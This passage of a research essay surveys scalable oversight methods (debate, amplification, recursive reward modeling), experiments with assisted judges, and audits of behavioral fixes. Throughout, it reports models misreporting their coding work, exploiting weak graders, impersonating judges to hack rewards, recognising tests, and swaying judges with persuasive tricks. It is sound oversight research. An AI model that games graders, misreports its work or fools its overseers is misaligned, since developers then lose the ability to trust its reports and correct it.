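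The proposal could be more useful for testing fixes. Recording both scores before and after each behavioral fix would give the paired effects needed to estimate trial-level surrogacy, at least for tasks with a robust measure.

### Forecasts and later models

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year the specific behavior he described would shrink greatly, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't verify the result, and checking is not much easier than doing the work. He reasoned that companies have a commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice and developers can measure.

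Some easily measured failures have become rarer. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to using the models for coding, reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Similarly, peralice found very low cheating rates for Fable 5.2 in most test environments.

*Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, warns that on long tasks the model sometimes stops before the work is done, especially at lower effort settings. It may end by listing what remains or offering to continue, which is more honest than claiming success but still a failure to finish.

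peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a programming task with a flawed grader and raised the target score so that the model could not easily reach it honestly. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured, and tuned its solution to the test cases. peralice's tentative conclusion is that Fable 5.2 lies, overstates its results and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

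Testers have found weaknesses in models' judgment on open-ended research. In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 but limited that conclusion to verifiable tasks.

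Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2. In a biology exercise, the model cited literature of only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Most participants said that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed, yet expert graders have never given a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model may well have helped, but participants' sense of its usefulness was not a reliable guide to whether their plans would work.

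These results fit Greenblatt's forecast that the failures hardest to measure would last longest, though poor judgment is not the same as dishonesty. They also don't repeat his projects with newer models, which would be a fairer test of his 70% forecast.

The apparent improvement is harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal workings during audits. The analysis linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related warning that the absence of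 observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

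## Scalable oversight as a way to measure the real outcome

If scalable oversight worked well enough, developers could estimate a fix's effect on T instead of inferring it from S. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

### Three ways to judge a long report

Suppose an AI agent writes a 100-page report concluding that a behavioral fix made another model honest. The conclusion is unsound because the agent put the test in a file called "scheming_test.py". A log on page 63 shows that the tested model saw this name, so it probably knew it was being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give a file name like this as an example of a mistake that human researchers are unlikely to make, so reviewers may not look for it.

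Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two copies of a strong AI compete to convince the reviewer. In the simplest version of *debate*:

1. Both debaters see the report and the question of whether its conclusion is sound.
2. Each gives an answer. Here, Alice answers that it is sound and Bob that it isn't.
3. They take turns making short statements and can quote parts of the report.
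4. The reviewer decides who won.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Bob might point out the file name. Alice might reply that the model had no access to file names, and Bob could then quote the line on page 63 where the model lists them. The reviewer only has to read that line, not the other 99 pages. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, Alice does best by not defending an unsound report.

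A debate can also settle a claim that is too large for anyone to check in full. Irving and colleagues show this with a count of prime numbers, and the same steps work for a report. If Alice claims that 1,200 of 1,048,576 transcripts contain a false statement, she must also split that total into a count for each half of the transcripts. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob picks it. After 20 halvings, the reviewer has only one transcript to read.

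In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time who checks answers directly can handle the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The same judge can handle PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class, by judging debates between perfect debaters. Real debaters are not perfect, and in the original scheme an honest debater might need an impractical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even against a dishonest debater who uses far more. Another problem is the *obfuscated argument*, a long and complicated case for a wrong answer that the honest debater can't rebut concisely.

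*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, which builds up judgments of hard problems from answers to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple form. A person answers a question with the help of a model M, and the developer trains M to imitate the answers the two produce together. The person then uses the improved M to answer harder questions.

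For the report, the reviewer might ask M whether the figures on each page match the logs and whether the tested model could have recognized the test. Suppose M can check one page and the reviewer can combine ten of its answers. Together they can check ten pages, and after training, M can check ten pages alone. With the new M, the reviewer can check all 100. But errors can also build up. If each page check has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and one error spoils the verdict, the verdict is wrong about 10% of the time for ten pages and 63% of the time for 100.

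*Recursive reward modeling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses AI assistants to help people rate AI work. The developer first trains an assistant on something people can rate, such as finding places where a report contradicts its own logs. Reviewers then rate whole reports with the assistant's notes beside them. The developer trains a reward model to predict these ratings and uses it to train the model that writes the reports. For harder reports, the developer trains a better assistant, which people rate with the first one's help.

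### Experiments with assisted judges

To find out whether such help works, researchers need tasks that the judges cannot do alone but that someone else can score. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts use the model, and any oversight method they like, until they are confident in the results. Experts score the results only after the non-experts have finished. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers improve the method and start again. They aim for a method that works the first time without experts.

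Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could replace the experts. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others covered 5,000-word stories that participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant, and they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. Each test had only five participants, and the researchers left out one from each because that person did too well without help.

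Early debate experiments used questions about the same stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had people debate at greater length before judges who could not read the story. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and that answer is wrong half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and also hid the stories from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it, while AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it.

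In these experiments, the debaters may have helped mostly by quoting a text that the judges couldn't see. But a reviewer of a research report usually has the whole report and needs help evaluating it. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate without hidden texts in 2024, it did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) hid the sources again. Human judges evaluated claims about COVID-19 using only the AI advisers' arguments, and debate improved their accuracy by about 10 points more than consultancy did.

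Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed solutions to coding problems or visual puzzles, a copy of that model criticized them, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. The critic helped when its verdicts were more accurate than the judge's and the judge checked the criticisms instead of summarizing them. A single critique did about as well as a full exchange with rebuttals.

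Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions suggest a useful check before anyone relies on a critic. The check requires problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the critic is more accurate than the judge.

The best procedure may also depend on how strong the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judges but did about 3% worse than debate with stronger ones.

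The largest recent study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026). Its 507 judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life, before and after reading an AI debate. By design, about half started with a false belief about the technology.

| Judges and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
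|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvements for people in debates and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, while the decline for Sonnet 4 fell just short of significance. Unlike consultancy, debate therefore helped people correct false beliefs. But random guessing would be right half the time, so a single person's verdict after a debate was still weak evidence.

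Debate can also reward persuasive style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. These tricks shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only debates in which the tricks had swayed at least one AI judge, so the result does not show how often ordinary debaters would mislead people. But training debaters to win would reward tricks like these if they worked.

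These methods may also work less well as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

### As a reward or as an audit

A developer can use an oversight method to score every attempt during training, or can train on easily checked tasks and use the method only occasionally, to audit whether a fix has carried over. Bowkis and colleagues mention both uses and note that the second may be more efficient.

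The first use now has some experimental support. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge did not see the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and it received a higher reward when the judge rejected them. Debate's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, which matters more than the two extra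 points because a developer could not tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

The debate worked only with limits on the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favored. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle flaw. For Kenton and colleagues, the most important open question is whether the benefit extends to tasks without checkable answers.

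*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows on a small scale that an unassisted judge can accept a larger share of a model's wrong answers as the model trains against it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters practiced school mathematics for rewards from a fixed AI judge. The best judge accepted 22% of the model's wrong answers before training and 54% late in training, while the model's accuracy on new problems stayed at 61%. A copy trained on the correct answers improved by about 5 points.

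Training had made the model's wrong answers more convincing to the same judge. A developer who measured the judge's accuracy only before training would have greatly overestimated its accuracy afterwards. This is a good reason to keep at least one oversight method out of training, as with other held-out tests, and use it only for audits.

Audits also need far fewer verdicts than training does. Wang's short training runs, with 64 attempts per step for 150 to 250 steps, each used between 9,600 and 16,000 verdicts. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a fix reduces the share of unsound research reports from 20% to 10%. If the verdicts are always right, about 200 reports from each version of the model are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer could use expert reviewers, AI critics and several hours of work to check each of those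 reports, but not every attempt in a training run.

The number rises quickly as verdicts become less accurate. The table assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on sound and unsound reports. Its accuracy figures come from the debates about hidden stories and from Carro and colleagues' experiments.

| Accuracy of verdicts | Reports needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 200 |
| 84% (people, hidden stories) | 650 |
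| 65% (groups with a weighted vote) | 4,000 |
| 58% (single judges) | 17,000 |

If verdicts are right only 58% of the time, a 10-point improvement shows up as about 1.5 points. An audit using such verdicts would take more judgments than one of Wang's training runs, so a developer would first need a more accurate way of judging.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly recommends guiding day-to-day changes with tests that take few resources, and periodically running more accurate, resource-intensive tests to check that the first kind are still informative. These periodic tests are like the randomized audits of product changes described earlier, except that here even the more accurate tests only estimate the true outcome.

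### Subtasks that still need judgment

Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to using existing methods on safety research. The first is that a hard question cannot always be broken into easy ones. A reviewer can check whether a model saw a file name. But the report may also depend on an experiment with a small model that researchers trained to deceive, and someone must judge how far its results apply to a much larger model. Experts disagree about such questions, and the report contains nothing that would settle them.

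This affects all three methods. In a debate, Alice and Bob may end up disagreeing about whether the small model is relevant, so the reviewer still has to make the same difficult judgment, with less to read. In amplification, a wrong answer to that question spreads to every later verdict that uses it. In recursive reward modeling, the assistant learns the reviewers' mistaken view.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. That seems likely for a report with a hidden factual error, like the one on page 63. It is less clear for a report whose facts are right but whose conclusion depends on one doubtful judgment. The paper mentions procedures that might help there too, such as careful selection of judges and the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and revise them after seeing the others'.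 But neither would help much if all the experts share the same wrong view.

### Evidence that fails together

The second objection is about how to combine people's judgments of the parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a user accept a model's answer only through checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is one half, ten independent checks would all pass a false claim less than one time in a thousand. But this calculation fails if the checks tend to make the same mistake.

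Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem in safety assessments, which may combine many studies. Suppose ten studies look for a dangerous tendency in a model, and each would miss it 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000059

or about 6 in a million. Now suppose they all assume that the model can't recognize a test. This assumption is false 10% of the time, and when it is false, every study misses the problem. To keep each study's overall miss rate at 30%, the miss rate when the assumption is true must be 22.2%, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3. The chance that all ten miss the problem is then

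0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222¹⁰ = 0.1000003

or just over 10%.

| Number of studies | All miss the problem, if independent | All miss it, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.00% |

After the third study, more studies of the same kind add almost nothing. One more study that does not depend on the assumption would reduce the 10% to about 3%, even if it also misses the problem 30% of the time.

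The mistake greatly affects the final assessment. Suppose researchers initially put the chance of a dangerous tendency at 20%, the studies never raise false alarms, and all ten find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 1.5 in a million if the studies are independent, but only to 2.4% if they share the assumption. The second figure is more than 16,000 times as high, although each study is equally accurate in both cases.

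Comparing the studies two at a time would give little warning, since the correlation between any two studies' errors is only 0.26. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a larger group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Dependence can also appear suddenly, for example if a new model gains an ability that many earlier studies had ruled out.

AI research may rest on more shared assumptions than human research does. Agents with the same parameters and training data are likely to make similar mistakes, and the people reviewing their work share biases of their own. Agents may also produce so many studies that nobody can trace how the studies depend on one another.

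Debate partly solves this problem, because Bob could tell the reviewer that all ten studies assume the model can't recognize a test. The reviewer would then stop treating the studies as independent, but would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false. An estimate of 1% instead of 10% would make the final risk estimate about ten times lower.

Using different kinds of checkers could reduce the correlation itself. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), language models checked one another's answers. On exam questions from many subjects, a checker of the same size from a different model family detected errors as well as a much stronger model. On trivia questions, where a checker needs to know the fact, stronger checkers did better. Different model families still learn from much the same human writing, so mixing them is unlikely to remove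 errors that most experts share.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest drawing on methods from safety-critical engineering, such as *Bayesian belief networks*, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People could then read the few studies carefully and would have fewer dependencies to trace. However, the new studies could score perfectly while preserving an assumption that was wrong in all the original ones.

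### Validating the oversight method

An assisted reviewer's verdict is also a surrogate, and a developer who relies on it assumes that fixes which improve the verdicts also improve the reports.

Suppose that on reports whose soundness is already known, reviewers with AI critics reject 80% of unsound reports and 10% of sound ones. Before a fix, 40% of a model's reports are unsound, so the reviewers reject 38% of its reports. The table compares two possible fixes.

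| | Before | Fix that improves the reports | Fix that hides the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that are unsound | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Unsound reports that reviewers reject | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Sound reports that reviewers reject | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All reports that reviewers reject | 38% | 24% | 22% |

The fix that only hides flaws looks slightly better than the one that halves them. To tell the two fixes apart, the developer needs to know how well reviewers detect flaws in each version's reports, not just how well they did in the method's first test.

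To measure this, a *red team*, whose job is to defeat the reviewers, can hide known errors in reports from each version. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise of this kind for whole collections of research papers. Such an exercise would reveal a general drop in detection like the one in the last column. But a red team can plant only errors it thinks of, and it might not think of the file name on page 63.

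Partial knowledge can help where no expert understands the whole task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can only rule out an answer in their own field. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the excluded answer 10% of the time, however its errors are spread. Multiplying that rate by three gives the model's error rate, even though nobody has identified a correct answer. This could make audits cheaper, but it requires a fixed list of answers and experts who are right about what they exclude.

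Tests for open-ended research still need to be built. AISI has called for benchmarks on tasks without a single verifiable solution, such as giving research advice. One proposal from Bowkis and colleagues is to give an agent the notes and code from a finished project and compare its continuation with what the human researchers did. Another is to test whether agents can predict sets of related events, which would show whether they handle correlated evidence well.

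Redwood Research suggests testing models in fields that people understand better than AI safety. For example, developers could remove most string theory from a model's training data and see whether the model makes sensible progress on questions that physicists have already studied. Developers could also use unpublished research, which a model cannot have read. Redwood Research names MIRI and CLR as organizations whose unpublished work may resemble the hardest research that developers want to automate.

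Developers could also weaken the oversight on purpose by training several copies of a model with reviewers of different quality, or on shorter and longer tasks, and then scoring all the copies with the best available review. If the models' behavior hardly depends on the quality of oversight during training, developers have more reason to expect good behavior on tasks that even the best reviewers can't check. If behavior gets much worse with weaker reviewers, the training method is probably fitting the model to their mistakes. Redwood Research doubts that the results will form a neat curve, and notes that experts may need many months to check a project that represents several years of human work.

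The same tests could validate an oversight method for use in audits. A developer would apply many fixes, use the assisted verdicts to estimate each fix's effect on research reports, and compare those estimates with the fixes' effects on the reports' actual soundness. A strong relationship across fixes would be evidence of trial-level surrogacy, which high accuracy on individual reports would not establish. This would require problems with known solutions and fixes that work in different ways.

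The developer would then have to assume that the relationship also holds for unsolved problems. This is a smaller step than going directly from coding tests to research, because the reviewers do the same kind of work on solved and unsolved problems. But the solved problems must include some that experts at the time got wrong, or a method that merely reproduces expert opinion would pass.
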